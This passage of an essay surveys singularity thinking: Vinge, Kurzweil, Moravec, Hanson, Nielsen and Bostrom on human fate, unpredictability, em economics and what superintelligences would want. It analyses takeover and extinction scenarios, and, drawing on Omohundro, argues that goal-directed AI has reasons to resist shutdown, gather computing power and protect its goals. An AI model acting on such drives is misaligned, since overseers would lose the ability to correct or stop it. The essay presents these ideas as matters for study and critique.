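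*Accelerando* dramatises Moravec's point. The successors trade in a system called Economics 2.0, which works so much better than human markets that people can't take part without altering themselves until they are no longer recognisably human. Stross also has a less cheerful view than Vinge of companies as living things, and his travellers meet an alien that turns out to be a self-aware financial fraud. The novel isn't evidence about real economies, but it is plausible that people could be shut out of markets this way, since human traders can no longer keep up with automated ones on stock exchanges. Robin Hanson later applied standard economics to a society of uploads in *The Age of Em* (2016).

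### What would they do with matter and energy?

In Kurzweil's sixth epoch, intelligence converts ordinary matter into "computronium", matter organised to do as much computing as physics allows. Once intelligence has nearly used up the matter nearby, it spreads through the universe, soon as fast as information can travel. He hopes there will be a way round the speed of light, though he calls this highly speculative.

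If no such way exists, the sixth epoch would end Kurzweil's accelerating growth. A civilisation expanding at a constant speed fills a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. After a thousand years, doubling that volume would take another 260 years, and after a million years, another 260,000. This doesn't contradict Kurzweil, who accepts that his law holds only until local matter is close to saturation. But it means the runaway growth he describes would be brief, and a very long period of slowing growth would follow.

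The same geometry supports Moravec's forecast that the frontier would matter less and less. If such a civilisation had been expanding for a thousand years, 27% of its territory would have been settled in the last century. After ten thousand years, only 3% would have been. Nearly everyone would live far from unclaimed matter and could gain only by using their own matter better or taking somebody else's.

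In Stross's novel, humanity's successors dismantle planets to build a Matrioshka brain, which consists of computing shells nested around a star like Russian dolls, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. But Stross suggests that such minds rarely travel, because the links between stars have too little bandwidth to transmit them. A being that depends on enormous bandwidth would find a long journey very isolating. Stross starts from much the same assumptions as Kurzweil but concludes that civilisations stay at home.

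If one branch in a million were willing to leave and take little with it, that branch would settle the other stars without the rest. But a civilisation will spread through the galaxy only if somebody in it wants to, and Kurzweil mostly assumes this. His law describes how capable a civilisation becomes, so it doesn't show that the civilisation would turn everything within reach into computers.

### Where would that leave humans?

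Vinge listed human extinction among the worst possible outcomes. He quoted Eric Drexler's remark that governments with sufficiently powerful technology might decide they no longer needed citizens. But he thought extinction might not be the most frightening possibility. A superhuman mind would probably have many components, some of which might be about as intelligent as a person. Some of these might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very humanlike but so devoted to one task that people today would consider them mentally ill. These components might be the closest thing to humans left.

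Vinge's best case was that humans would become their own successors and treat kindly those who chose to stay unaltered, perhaps even letting them feel like the masters of godlike slaves. When discussing rules built into machines, he had imagined a servant a thousand times as capable as its owner, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. He added that one of his wishes might be to become such a being.

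Kurzweil expects much the same arrangement, and thinks that serving the people who remain biological will take only a trivial part of the available intelligence. In one of the book's invented conversations, a woman from 2004 worries that a machine from 2048 will keep her happy and ignorant. The machine tells her that she can understand what it is doing if she really wants to, but she would have to be enhanced. People who can't understand what the machines serving them are doing have very little control over them.

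Kurzweil expects machines to serve people because he thinks they will descend from human designs and respect their origins. But humans descend from other apes and have not shown them much respect.

In a 1995 *Wired* profile, which Elon University quotes in its archive of predictions, Moravec suggested keeping humans comfortable by taxing fully automated corporations and giving everyone the money as a pension from birth. If the automated economy doubled every year, after ten years a 0.1% tax would raise as much as the whole economy had produced at the start. The hard part would be collecting the tax from corporations that are more intelligent than the government.

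In this retirement, humans would enjoy unprecedented wealth and health, but might have the status of pets or animals in a nature preserve (The Futurist, 1999). This retirement might also be temporary. According to a summary of *Superhumanism*, the same *Wired* profile (Platt, 1995), the robots would first spread into space, and their civilisation would eventually absorb the Earth. Moravec considered this outcome both desirable and inevitable.

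Moravec was open about how confident he was in each part of this story. His *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec* states that *Robot* argues that human-level machines will arrive in less than fifty years and suggests arrangements for a comfortable human life, but that its concluding chapters "speculate" about the distant future. The pension is therefore a proposal, while the bush-shaped bodies and the fate of the Earth are speculation guided by a few principles.

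| Human fate | Who describes it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Vinge | The successors want what humans need, or harm them without caring |
| Merger | Kurzweil, Moravec, Vinge's best case | Minds can join with machines or move into them, and still count as human |
| Benign neglect | Nielsen | The successors have little use for what humans need |
| Guardianship | Kurzweil, Moravec, Vinge's best case | The successors value humans, or humans can compel their help |
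| Displacement | Stross | The successors take over the economy and the planets, and humans can flee |

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued for benign neglect in the 1998 discussion. He thought Vinge had assumed a "Dominant AI" that takes control of every area where humans care about being in charge. Nielsen doubted that great intelligence leads to this. He pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and said that a very intelligent being may have neither the desire nor the ability to run everybody else's life.

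Nielsen's more extreme example was bacteria. Either humans or bacteria can be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on the definition, because they mostly live in different ways and need different things. Superintelligent machines might likewise occupy a niche that humans have never seriously used, and so have little reason to compete with them. Much of human life could then go on as before. People might even benefit from the machines as they have from *Penicillium*, the mould that produces penicillin, though Nielsen added that one could equally say the mould has harnessed humans.

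Vinge found this plausible. Superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, and humans might mistake them for a force of nature. But he worried that second- and third-rate superhumans might remain where people live.

Nielsen's examples show that greater intelligence needn't mean total control, but they don't show that living in a different niche keeps anyone safe. Humans live alongside bacteria partly because they can't get rid of them, and kill them by the billion wherever they cause trouble. Gorillas and farmers live very differently, but both need land, and gorillas have lost much of it to farmers who had nothing against them. Even if superintelligences had different interests from humans, they would leave humans alone only if they also wanted different resources.

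Nielsen and Kurzweil are hardest to reconcile on this point. A civilisation that can turn any ordinary matter into computronium has a use for the Earth. It would still give up little by sparing the Earth, which has only about one part in 450 of the mass of the planets and receives less than half a billionth of the sun's light. A single civilisation that cared even slightly about humans could easily leave it alone. Competing civilisations would find that harder, because whichever of them used the Earth would gain a little over the others. The outlook for unaltered humans therefore depends more on what their successors value and how fiercely those successors compete than on how intelligent they are.

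Vinge never claimed to know which of these futures was most likely. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* he called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic scenario for the near future, but added that it could itself be catastrophic.

### What would people live for?

If the successors are kind and stay kind, humans would get nearly everything they asked for. Nick Bostrom examined that case in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book of fictional lectures with interruptions from students. He assumes a "solved world", in which technology has developed about as far as it can and people have settled their political problems. He asks whether people would have anything left to do in such a world, but doesn't argue that it will happen.

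Bostrom distinguishes two ways humans could become unnecessary. In "shallow redundancy", machines do all the paid work, and people fill their time with exercise, study, raising children and hobbies. In "deep redundancy", those activities lose their practical point too. Nobody needs to exercise if a drug produces the same fitness, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge straight into the brain. A robot might also be a better parent, and people would then wonder whether they were harming their children by raising them themselves.

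He offers five replies to the fear that such a life would be empty. Technology could give people far more pleasure than anything available now. Their experiences could also be rich in beauty and understanding. They could do things for their own sake. They could set themselves goals that only their own effort would satisfy, like a climber who refuses to take a helicopter to the summit. Finally, other people and traditions could give them reasons to act. For example, a friend might want you in particular to come to a birthday party, and a robot couldn't take your place even if it were more charming.

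Chess gives some support to the idea that people can find purpose in goals they set themselves. Computers have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, and people play as eagerly as ever. But nobody has yet tried living for games alone, with no possibility of being useful. Today's players also have jobs, families and worries that a machine can't take over, so chess doesn't have to supply all the purpose in their lives.

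Boredom is a smaller problem than it first appears, because people in a solved world could alter their brains so that they never felt it. Bostrom recognises that their lives might still be uninteresting. For example, the mind that Vinge compares to a tape loop might be perfectly content, because contentment would be part of what it repeats.

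## Why is the future after the singularity said to be unforeseeable?

Vinge chose the word "singularity" because he thought the future beyond it could not be foreseen. In the 1995 *Wired* interview he said that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". He still liked to describe that future, but he told the Extropians that he usually did so "after acknowledging that I shouldn't have any business doing so". If he was wrong about unpredictability, then forecasts of merged minds, robot-funded pensions and dismantled planets can be criticised like any others. Bostrom treated Unpredictability as one of three claims, so he could ask whether a singularity without it would still be one, but for Vinge the event would lose the feature it was named for.

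Vinge and his readers had at least five reasons for thinking that nobody could foresee what would happen after the singularity, and they often conflated them. It helps to consider the reasons separately, because being unable to predict something, being unable to imagine it, and being unable to understand an explanation of it are different limitations.

### Models made for human affairs

Vinge's main reason for calling the future after the singularity unforeseeable was that every forecast assumes some things stay fixed, and the singularity could change them. Of his reasons, this is the closest to his definition of the singularity as a point where people must discard their models. For example, an economist forecasting wages can assume that a new worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, and that each worker does one job at a time. If a firm could copy a trained mind in an afternoon,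 the supply of workers would depend on the price of computers, and a century of wage data would describe conditions that no longer existed. Similarly, models of war assume that soldiers can die, and models of elections assume that voters can't be copied.

Yudkowsky took the idea further in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He wrote that people who ask how the singularity will change the world usually picture today's world with one thing altered. He traced their default assumptions about the rest to evolution, the everyday behaviour of matter and the way mortals deal with one another, and claimed that none of the three would survive. He therefore proposed a test that anyone arguing about life after the singularity must be able to program the argument into a blank AI that shares no human assumptions. When asked what life would be like, his own answer was "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

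The test is useful for identifying people who take for granted that a superintelligence would get bored or want to be in charge. But an argument might pass it, and Hanson believed his did. In July 1998 he offered the Extropians a paper with mathematical predictions about one aspect of post-singularity behaviour, which he said he had derived from first principles. Dan Clemmensen, a member of the list, admired the reasoning but replied that it started from "a bunch of reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about how a superintelligence would work and what would motivate it.

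Clemmensen was right that the conclusions could be no more reliable than the assumptions. That is true of any forecast, but one of the form "if they want this, they will do that" at least shows which assumptions matter. Even in the comment where Yudkowsky says he can't model the singularity, he expects superintelligence to reshape the Earth and Sun into computing elements.

A V-shaped graph follows a different rule on each side of its point, and both rules are equally simple. Similarly, the failure of familiar models after the singularity is a good reason to distrust extrapolation from human history, but it doesn't rule out finding models that fit the new conditions.

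### Characters more intelligent than their author

Campbell's objection to Vinge's story becomes a general argument if it applies to prediction as well as fiction. To know exactly what a greater mind would do, a person would have to find the same answer it finds, and anyone who could do that reliably would be just as intelligent. A mind that is only faster does not present this obstacle. According to *Vinge law*, the science fiction writer Larry Niven also thought faster minds were much easier to write than greater ones.

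Vinge expected people in other creative fields to run into the same trouble, as one symptom of the approaching singularity. He had heard comic book writers worry about how to produce spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. That seems to be a different problem, because those writers could imagine the effects but feared that nobody would be impressed.

The argument holds for exact predictions, but people rarely need those. Someone locked out of their house can't say how a locksmith will open the door, but can predict with some confidence that it will soon be open. A more skilled locksmith's method is harder to guess, but the result is easier to predict. The prediction is possible only because the householder knows what the locksmith is trying to do. Knowing that a superintelligence will probably succeed doesn't help a forecaster who doesn't know its goals.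 The difficulty therefore lies in the machine's motives rather than its intelligence, as Clemmensen had said.

### Goldfish, insects and universal computers

Vinge also compared humans after the singularity to goldfish, and Hanson quoted him as calling them "permanently clueless" about the posthuman world. This claim is more drastic than Campbell's, because a goldfish can't even be taught about the stock market, let alone predict it. If humans were in that position, even a helpful superintelligence could not explain to them what was going on.

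Hanson replied that this treats intelligence as a ladder on which no creature can understand another much higher up. He thought goldfish fail to understand humans because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. In his view, the important step was the general language ability that human ancestors acquired, perhaps to keep track of who thought what about whom in a large tribe. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, and far more restricted ones. Humans are already general systems, and so are some very stupid computer programs, which Hanson thought could understand almost anything if it was explained in enough detail.

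He accepted that understanding the most capable new minds might require concepts nobody has yet developed, but saw little reason to think that humans couldn't develop them or learn them from others. As an example, he cited how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after a few years of serious work. That example favours his argument, because humans invented the idea of a quantum computer.

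Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen commenters, argued from the theory of computing. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, and so can a person with pencil and paper. Sullivan therefore compared the gap between humans and superintelligences to the gap between an old processor and a newer one. A difference in kind would be like that between a wristwatch and a computer, and he thought that believing in such a gap above humans was a matter of faith. Vinge conceded in reply that he didn't expect superhumans to work out first causes or to calculate effectively with infinite numbers.

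The condition "given enough time and memory" is hard to meet. Kurzweil estimated that one human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Someone working through those by hand, at one a second, would need more than 300 million years to reproduce a single second of thought. They might also follow every step without understanding the thought, just as a child can divide fractions by turning one upside down without knowing why this works. To understand a superintelligence, people would need a summary. Astronomers can understand stars without tracking their atoms because a few quantities, such as mass and temperature, explain most of what a star does. Nobody knows whether the important facts about a superintelligence could be condensed that far.

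Hanson's choice of where to draw the line is also suspicious. By evolutionary standards, humans built a civilisation very soon after they became able to, so they are probably not far above the minimum intelligence needed. It would be a coincidence if that minimum were also the last point at which understanding changes in kind. Hanson could answer that the same coincidence occurs in computing, where some extremely simple machines are already universal and more elaborate ones add only speed, memory and convenience. Whether that answer works depends on how far understanding resembles computing, and neither side had a theory of that.

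In the email discussion with his colleagues, the programmer Hal Finney accepted that humans might be like insects next to posthumans, and asked whether this would make posthumans unpredictable. Insects probably understand nothing, but they act on a built-in model of the world. A butterfly finds flowers and avoids large animals. Humans are large animals that sometimes catch butterflies, so the butterfly's model of humans is correct to that extent. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches do even better and have thrived around humans. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour while having no idea of the thought behind it.

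Finney is right that prediction doesn't require understanding, but his examples are mostly species that did well. The Xerces blue, a butterfly that lived on the sand dunes of San Francisco, presumably avoided large animals too. That instinct didn't help when the city spread over most of its habitat, and the butterfly died out in the early 1940s. Creatures that can predict only some of what a greater mind does may fail to predict the actions that kill them.

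### Too fast to follow

Even if Hanson was right that humans could understand anything with enough explanation, they would still need time to take it in. Earlier that summer, Sullivan had described superhuman minds as bigger and faster but understandable. He added that a detailed understanding might be out of date by the time it came, as if an old processor were used to break codes that a much newer one changed every day. If discoveries started to come a hundred times faster, a specialist who can absorb a year's discoveries in a year would be 99 years behind after twelve months.

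Finney expected new ideas to leave the laboratories far faster than society could adopt them, producing a "social shear" between people racing ahead and people hanging back. Hanson replied that there have always been more ideas than anyone could put into practice, and that how fast people absorb change has long limited growth. On that view, research might become impossible to follow while shops and streets still changed slowly enough for residents to follow. This would no longer hold if machines also ran the factories and bought the products.

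Hanson came to think that timing was the central issue. He expected most thoughtful people to agree that their descendants' world would be very hard to imagine after a billion years of improving technology. Vinge was radical in suggesting that a comparable change might take only a few years. If a billion years of progress took five years, each day would bring more than half a million years of progress.

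Vinge supported this with a comparison to natural selection, in which faster simulation brings faster progress. Hanson objected that growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the previous century without much increase in growth. Finney replied that computers might not have been powerful enough yet to matter. Vinge called it foolish to bet, but when he ranked the possibilities in September 1998, he put a very hard takeoff first and no singularity second.

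Even a very hard takeoff would make it harder to follow events more than it would make it harder to predict the result. A chemist can't follow the reactions in an explosion as they happen, but can often calculate beforehand which gases it will leave. Speed is a serious obstacle for forecasters who need to watch each stage before predicting the next. Many do, including anyone who planned to correct mistakes along the way.

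### Questions that no longer fit

The last reason is that some questions about the future, such as how many people will be alive in 2200 and whether they will be happier than people today, may have no correct answer. If minds can copy themselves, merge and split, as Vinge expected, there may be no correct number of people for even a superintelligence to find. Vinge wrote in 1998 that self-awareness had once been the most concrete thing in life, and still was for most people, but that it became more "diffuse and elusive" the closer he looked at it. He expected "some big surprises" if people got tools for working on it directly.

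Vinge also told the Extropians that "enhanced embryo" seems the wrong name for a child because so much has changed, even though the embryo grew into the child and the child includes whatever the embryo had. He thought "us" might be equally misleading as a name for whoever came out of the singularity.

Concepts can fail in this way even when people can foresee what will happen. In the 1960s, doctors had to decide what "dead" meant because ventilators had begun to keep hearts beating in patients whose brains had stopped working. Someone could have predicted such patients decades earlier, in plain physical terms, without knowing which word doctors would use for them. Vinge's essay on bacteria and corporations similarly describes post-singularity minds in terms of network nodes and the capacity of their links. In 1998 he offered this description, with a "sic" and a smile, as one "possible flavor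 of unknowability".

Sullivan pointed out that whether the future is foreseeable depends on the kind of description a person wants. If human beings dissolved into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities", no novelist could write about them, yet an economist might record "nothing more than a modest increase in GNP". The economist's forecast would be correct but almost useless to someone wondering whether to merge in this way. Bostrom similarly distinguished between understanding posthuman life and predicting posthuman behaviour. Humans might be no more able than goldfish to grasp what posthuman life is like from the inside, but they might still predict a good deal of what posthumans do.

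Values after the singularity are hard to foresee too. The Australian writer Damien Broderick suspected that history might offer no guidance for conduct after the singularity, apart from game theory and the laws of physics. Posthumans may well judge their lives by standards that nobody holds now. People today can still ask whether those lives would be good by present standards, just as they judge ancient Rome without expecting the Romans to agree.

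### How much does a prediction have to tell?

Michael Nielsen thought the dispute depended on what people meant by a prediction. He took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and pointed out that a prediction requires only a reason to consider some outcomes more likely than others, not certainty. Nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 American presidential election, but the available information made it very probable. The post-singularity world would be completely unpredictable only if people had no reason to favour any outcome over any other.

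Nielsen divided Vinge's position into three hypotheses. The first, which he had already questioned, was that Dominant AI would appear. The second, the "Incomprehensibility Hypothesis", was that nobody can make predictions beyond that point. The third, the "Defeatist Hypothesis", was that new technology will make possible anything the laws of physics allow, so there is no point in trying to predict. Nielsen found the second and third much too pessimistic, but he was unsure whether anyone could say much about social, political and economic institutions, since these are hard enough to forecast for existing societies.

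By Nielsen's standard, total unpredictability is almost impossible to defend, because a forecaster who justifiably moves from 50% to 51% has refuted it. That is a low bar, since people mostly want to know whether humans will survive and who will be in charge, and a slight preference for one answer wouldn't help them much. Even if the future isn't totally unpredictable, it could still be unknowable in the ways people care about.

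The position of Chislenko's Concept Horizon depends on who is predicting. Michael Lorrey argued that such a horizon would keep receding because people would become more intelligent as they approached the singularity, and so would see further. Nobody would therefore ever reach the singularity. A list member called den Otter objected that superintelligence would arrive at a definite time. Both could be right, since the first superintelligence would arrive on a particular date even if the limit of what a given person can foresee kept moving.

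Lorrey supposed that people in tribal societies already found the internet civilisation "superhumanly incomprehensible". This example works against him, because those people have the same kind of brain as programmers and their children can become programmers. They lack only familiarity with computers. His idea of a moving horizon also assumes that the observer improves. Someone whose mind does not improve will see no further next year, and will fall further behind those who do.

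Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would properly regard the singularity as a horizon, but he still preferred the word "singularity". The human mind had been naturally flexible enough to cope with past technological horizons, but he thought this change would very likely be as great as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee or a goldfish. He also disliked how "horizon" suggests that the person who arrives is the same one who set out.

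### Sandberg's warning

The Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg had sorted the singularities that people talked about into three varieties, which Broderick reported in his comment:

- The Transcension: humans change, through augmentation or uploading, into something completely different and unknowable.
- The Inflexion Point: progress follows an S-curve, and this is where it stops speeding up and begins to slow.
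- The Wall, or Prediction Horizon: a date after which people can't predict or understand much, because events become too strange.

An Inflexion Point doesn't make the future unknowable. Broderick attributed the apparent similarity between the Wall and the Transcension to ignorance. The Wall describes what people can't foresee, and the Transcension adds a belief about what the future holds. But being unable to foresee the future is no reason to think it will be miraculous.

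Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous of the three because it was the most overwhelming. He complained that many discussions ended when somebody declared that nobody could predict anything about the post-singularity world, much as believers end an argument with "It is the Will of God". He also thought the idea made people feel helpless. Hanson likewise wrote that "unknowable" had become a mental block for many intelligent people. He added that Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyse what came after the singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke them.

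This affects how much weight to give the agreement of people who believe the claim. If they stop looking for things they could predict, they will find very few, and the claim will look better supported than it is. But the effect doesn't bear directly on whether the claim is true, since a discouraging belief can be correct.

### What Vinge gave up

Vinge did not rebuke his fans, but he admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher ones in a general way. Several of the points behind his intuition against that view assumed that superhumans would resemble computer systems distributed over many machines. He thought a "mild form" of his claim was "still very credible", namely that progress and technology in a superhuman world would at the very least be qualitatively different from those of the past and less knowable.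 Hanson later granted one possibility Vinge had raised, that of "styles of cognition possible to higher technologies that are radically different from ours".

Vinge still held the strong claim as an intuition, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more "level-headed view" increasingly plausible. The self-aware part of the human mind is probably a small part of the whole, and people depend on unconscious processes even for creativity. A superhuman might be built the same way. Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* describes a mind as a society of simpler agents. Vinge borrowed this idea to imagine a superhuman as an enormously complicated internal society with a decision-maker at the top no deeper than a human. To other people, such a being would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

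This picture makes the goldfish comparison much less convincing. Humans could ask the being what it wanted and understand the reply, though perhaps neither side could explain how it had reached its conclusions. Chess grandmasters, for example, often see the right move at once and then have to search for the reasons. The being might lie, but that is a problem of trust, which humans also have with one another.

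Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge "for some reason still likes to use that word". Vinge's own remarks also fit the mild claim better. He said that speculating about superhumans was fun, and that in a soft takeoff it would be "a matter of life and death". If the strong claim were true, such speculation could not save anyone. Yudkowsky thought that this sort of debate had to be about the dynamics of a specific AI, or it would become "battling analogies" that nobody could resolve. In 1998 there was no such AI to examine, so the disputants relied on analogies to goldfish, insects and old processors.

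### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper had argued decades earlier that nobody can predict the course of history, and he needed no superhuman minds to do it. His target was historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which scholars can forecast its future. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasons roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
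2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of human history.

Popper's argument depends on the claim that future knowledge can't be predicted. To predict calculus exactly in 1600, a mathematician would have had to invent it then, so it would no longer have been a future discovery. Popper claimed to have proved more generally that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. He still thought some social prediction was possible. Economists, for example, could say what would happen under given conditions, as long as new knowledge didn't change those conditions.

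People can also predict that a discovery will come, or what effects it will have, without knowing its content. Kurzweil's curve is a forecast of this kind. Popper's argument limits such forecasts only where the outcome depends on that content, as it usually does over a century.

If Popper is right, ordinary human progress already makes the distant future unpredictable, so the singularity is special only if superintelligence adds something further. It could shorten the time for which forecasts are useful. If a forecast about society becomes useless after fifty years of new discoveries, it would become useless in six months if discoveries came a hundred times faster. This is a difference of degree, and it depends on the disputed claims about speed.

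Popper's proof is about predicting one's own discoveries. A teacher can predict what a pupil will learn next year because the teacher already knows it. A superintelligence might be able to predict human science in the same way, but humans could not predict a superintelligence's discoveries like this because they would not already know them.

Vinge's strong claim would add most to Popper's argument by limiting what people can understand. Popper's argument implies only that people must wait for future knowledge. Physicists in 1900 couldn't have predicted quantum mechanics, but those who lived long enough could learn it. On Vinge's strong claim, people who stayed human could never learn some future knowledge, however long they waited. Sullivan made the same distinction when he wrote that Vinge's worry was about "being unable to imagine possibilities at all". People in 1798 couldn't have predicted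 1898, he said, and people in 1898 couldn't have predicted 1998, but Benjamin Franklin had already thought of preserving the dead to revive them later. The strong claim requires ideas that nobody today, however inventive, could have even in outline. Nobody can give an example of such an idea, because they would have to think of it first.

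## What can be said about minds greater than ours?

Vinge's milder claim was that a superhuman world would be less knowable than the past, which means people could still know something about it. Forecasters do best to predict the results of a greater mind's actions rather than the actions themselves. Someone waiting for a locksmith, for example, can be fairly sure the door will be opened without knowing how. Yudkowsky calls this "Vingean uncertainty".

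### Predicting the result without the moves

*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, explains the idea using Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers couldn't predict its exact moves, because if they could, they could have played as well as it did. But they knew it would try to win, because they had written the rule it used to choose its moves.

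Chess ratings show how good a prediction of the result can be. The standard Elo formula converts the gap between two players' ratings into the stronger player's expected score, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 0.91 per game, and one rated 800 points above should score about 0.99. As the gap grows, the weaker player can be more confident of losing, even with less idea of how it will happen.

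A thought experiment separates predicting a player's moves from predicting who will win. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, its opponent writes down how likely each legal move seems. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, using those probabilities. The opponent has the same expectations about each move from both programs, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move that seemed unlikely is probably a good one the opponent overlooked if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does. The belief that Deep Blue will win is therefore extra knowledge that can't be derived from the probabilities. It comes from knowing that Deep Blue chooses moves because they lead to a win.

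The effect disappears in games simple enough for people to play perfectly. A superintelligence could not beat a competent adult at noughts and crosses, and its moves would not surprise them much.

The chess example works because Deep Blue's opponents know its goal and the rules limit what can happen. The program can make only legal moves, and every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Someone forecasting a post-singularity civilisation has no such list of outcomes and may not know what anyone in it wants. Elo ratings also summarise thousands of earlier games, whereas people have no record of contests with minds far beyond their own. Ability predicts little without a known goal, so a more informative forecast needs to draw on physics, economics or some argument about goals.

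### What no mind can do

In 1998 Michael Nielsen approached this question by starting with what the laws of nature forbid. According to special relativity, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, so faster-than-light signalling is very probably impossible for everybody. Another of his examples dates from 1982, when two groups of researchers proved that quantum mechanics rules out a machine that copies unknown quantum states, using only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Nielsen concluded that people can learn a lot about the limits of future technology without knowing what that technology will be.

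Such limits can have practical consequences. If a sender encodes a message in quantum states that an eavesdropper doesn't know, the eavesdropper can't make a perfect copy to study later, however intelligent it is.

Other limits apply to computing. Nielsen cited a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, in which the solver must work out the output of a network of simple logic gates from a short set of instructions for generating it. Short instructions can describe an enormous network. If each gate's number has 300 binary digits, there can be about 10⁹⁰ gates, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe. Computer scientists have proved that some cases require a vast amount of work on any ordinary computer. The proof doesn't cover quantum computers, although Nielsen thought it did. Most experts would still expect the conclusion to hold for them.

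Greater minds also face limits on what they can predict. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball, whose path nobody can predict for more than 12 bounces because nobody can measure its position more finely than the size of an atom. Each bounce multiplies the error. If the factor is five, an error of a ten-billionth of a metre grows to more than two centimetres after 12 bounces, about the width of the ball. Measuring a thousand times more finely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces, so a superintelligence would be hardly better than a physicist at predicting the ball's path. However, it might not need to predict the path, since it could rebuild the table to control where the ball went.

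Nielsen's examples persuaded Vinge on one point, that there are clear goals nobody could reach. Vinge recalled having claimed somewhere, possibly through one of his characters, that after the singularity people might reach any goal they could state, if success could be measured objectively.

The main objection to forecasting from limits is that they rule out few of the outcomes people care about. The speed of light, for example, is compatible with both a civilisation that looks after humans and one that has killed them all. Some of today's limits may also be misconceptions, as Vinge suspected of a few barriers that people regard as immutable.

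### What competition would select

Hanson was more confident than Nielsen that institutions could be forecast. Much of *The Age of Em* (2016), his book on the economics of uploads, or "ems", depends on an argument about wages. Suppose that an em's work earns $60,000 a year and that running the em costs $2,000. Whoever can copy it gains $58,000 a year from each copy, so they and their rivals make more. The extra workers drive wages down until another copy earns barely more than the $2,000 it costs to run. Human wages have stayed far above subsistence in rich countries partly because nobody can copy a human worker.

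The argument holds even if few ems want copies of themselves. If 99% refuse to be copied and the other 1% double in number every month, the willing ems will outnumber the rest after seven months. A forecaster can therefore predict what the typical em will be like from which traits spread, without knowing what the first ems wanted.

Hanson had published an earlier version of these ideas in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008. The printed article said that he expected an upheaval more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He wrote on his blog that this was a bit too bold, and that his last draft to the magazine said only that there "may" be an upheaval as dramatic as those two. Vinge praised the article for its "spectacular insights while avoiding much of the distracting weirdness", though he thought some weirdness got in towards the end.

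Hanson could avoid the weirdness largely because ems are human minds. They may run a thousand times faster than people, but they want status, friends and sleep for the same reasons their originals did. In Vinge's terms they are weakly superhuman, so the book forecasts a world where the hardest part of Vinge's problem hasn't yet arisen. Hanson also assumes that ems will come before other machines as capable as people. That order now looks unlikely, because the AI systems that were passing bar exams by 2024 were not copies of anyone's brain.

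The wage argument applies to any worker that owners can copy cheaply, uploaded or not. Its weak point is that it requires competition. A world government, or a superintelligence with no rivals, could limit copying and pay whatever it liked. Bostrom thought economic reasoning would predict some of the behaviour of independent competing agents after the singularity, but he suspected there might be only one agent.

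### What greater minds would want

Without competitors to constrain it, a superintelligence would do whatever served its goals. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that people can predict some of its behaviour without knowing those goals, because very different goals require the same intermediate steps. One of his examples was a robot that plays chess. It can't win games while it is switched off, so unless its designers take precautions, it has a reason to resist being switched off. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to acquire some. It would also win fewer games if someone gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to protect the goal it has. A robot with the goal of curing malaria would have the same reasons to do these things.

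People can use the same reasoning to recognise intelligence from what it builds. Arbital gives the example of explorers who find a giant alien machine containing superconducting cables. They could guess that somebody wanted to move electricity efficiently, even if they didn't know what the electricity was for.

Omohundro's argument works best for a machine with a large, open-ended goal. A robot whose goal is to win one game this afternoon gains little from taking over a data centre, and a mind with no consistent goal might not follow the pattern. Designers may also find ways to counteract these tendencies, as Omohundro allowed. Even where the argument holds, it mostly predicts the early stages. A superintelligence with the goal of filling the universe with happy people would start by gathering energy and materials, and so would one with the goal of filling it with park benches.

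Park benches are Bostrom's example. In 1998 he saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into as many of them as possible, except that he couldn't imagine why anyone would build it. He thought this gave forecasters a way to predict final goals too:

1. People will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they can influence its values.
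2. Unless they make a serious mistake, it will have the values they intend.
3. It will not change its most fundamental values, because the urge to rebel in favour of some worthier purpose is at most a feature of human psychology.
4. Its technology will let it reshape the world to fit those values.
5. The world will therefore settle into whatever state contains the most of what its creators valued.

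Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis". It holds that each plausible set of values defines a track, and that once events are on a track, they follow it to the end. If it is right, forecasters would need to consider only the values that influential people are likely to hold when superintelligence arrives, and there might be fairly few of those.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. If the builders can make a serious mistake, forecasters also have to consider all the goals that nobody intended, and the list of tracks is no longer short. Bostrom later took this possibility much more seriously. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he treated giving a machine the right values as a hard unsolved problem.

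The final step is also doubtful, because few people want the greatest possible amount of anything they value. Someone who enjoys company, solitude and an occasional surprise doesn't want a universe full of any one of them. Builders would have to weigh such values against one another and against those of other builders, and two groups with the same list of values might still choose very different worlds. Bostrom recognised that even people who knew the winning value might be unable to work out what arrangement of matter would maximise it.

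### The sky as a test

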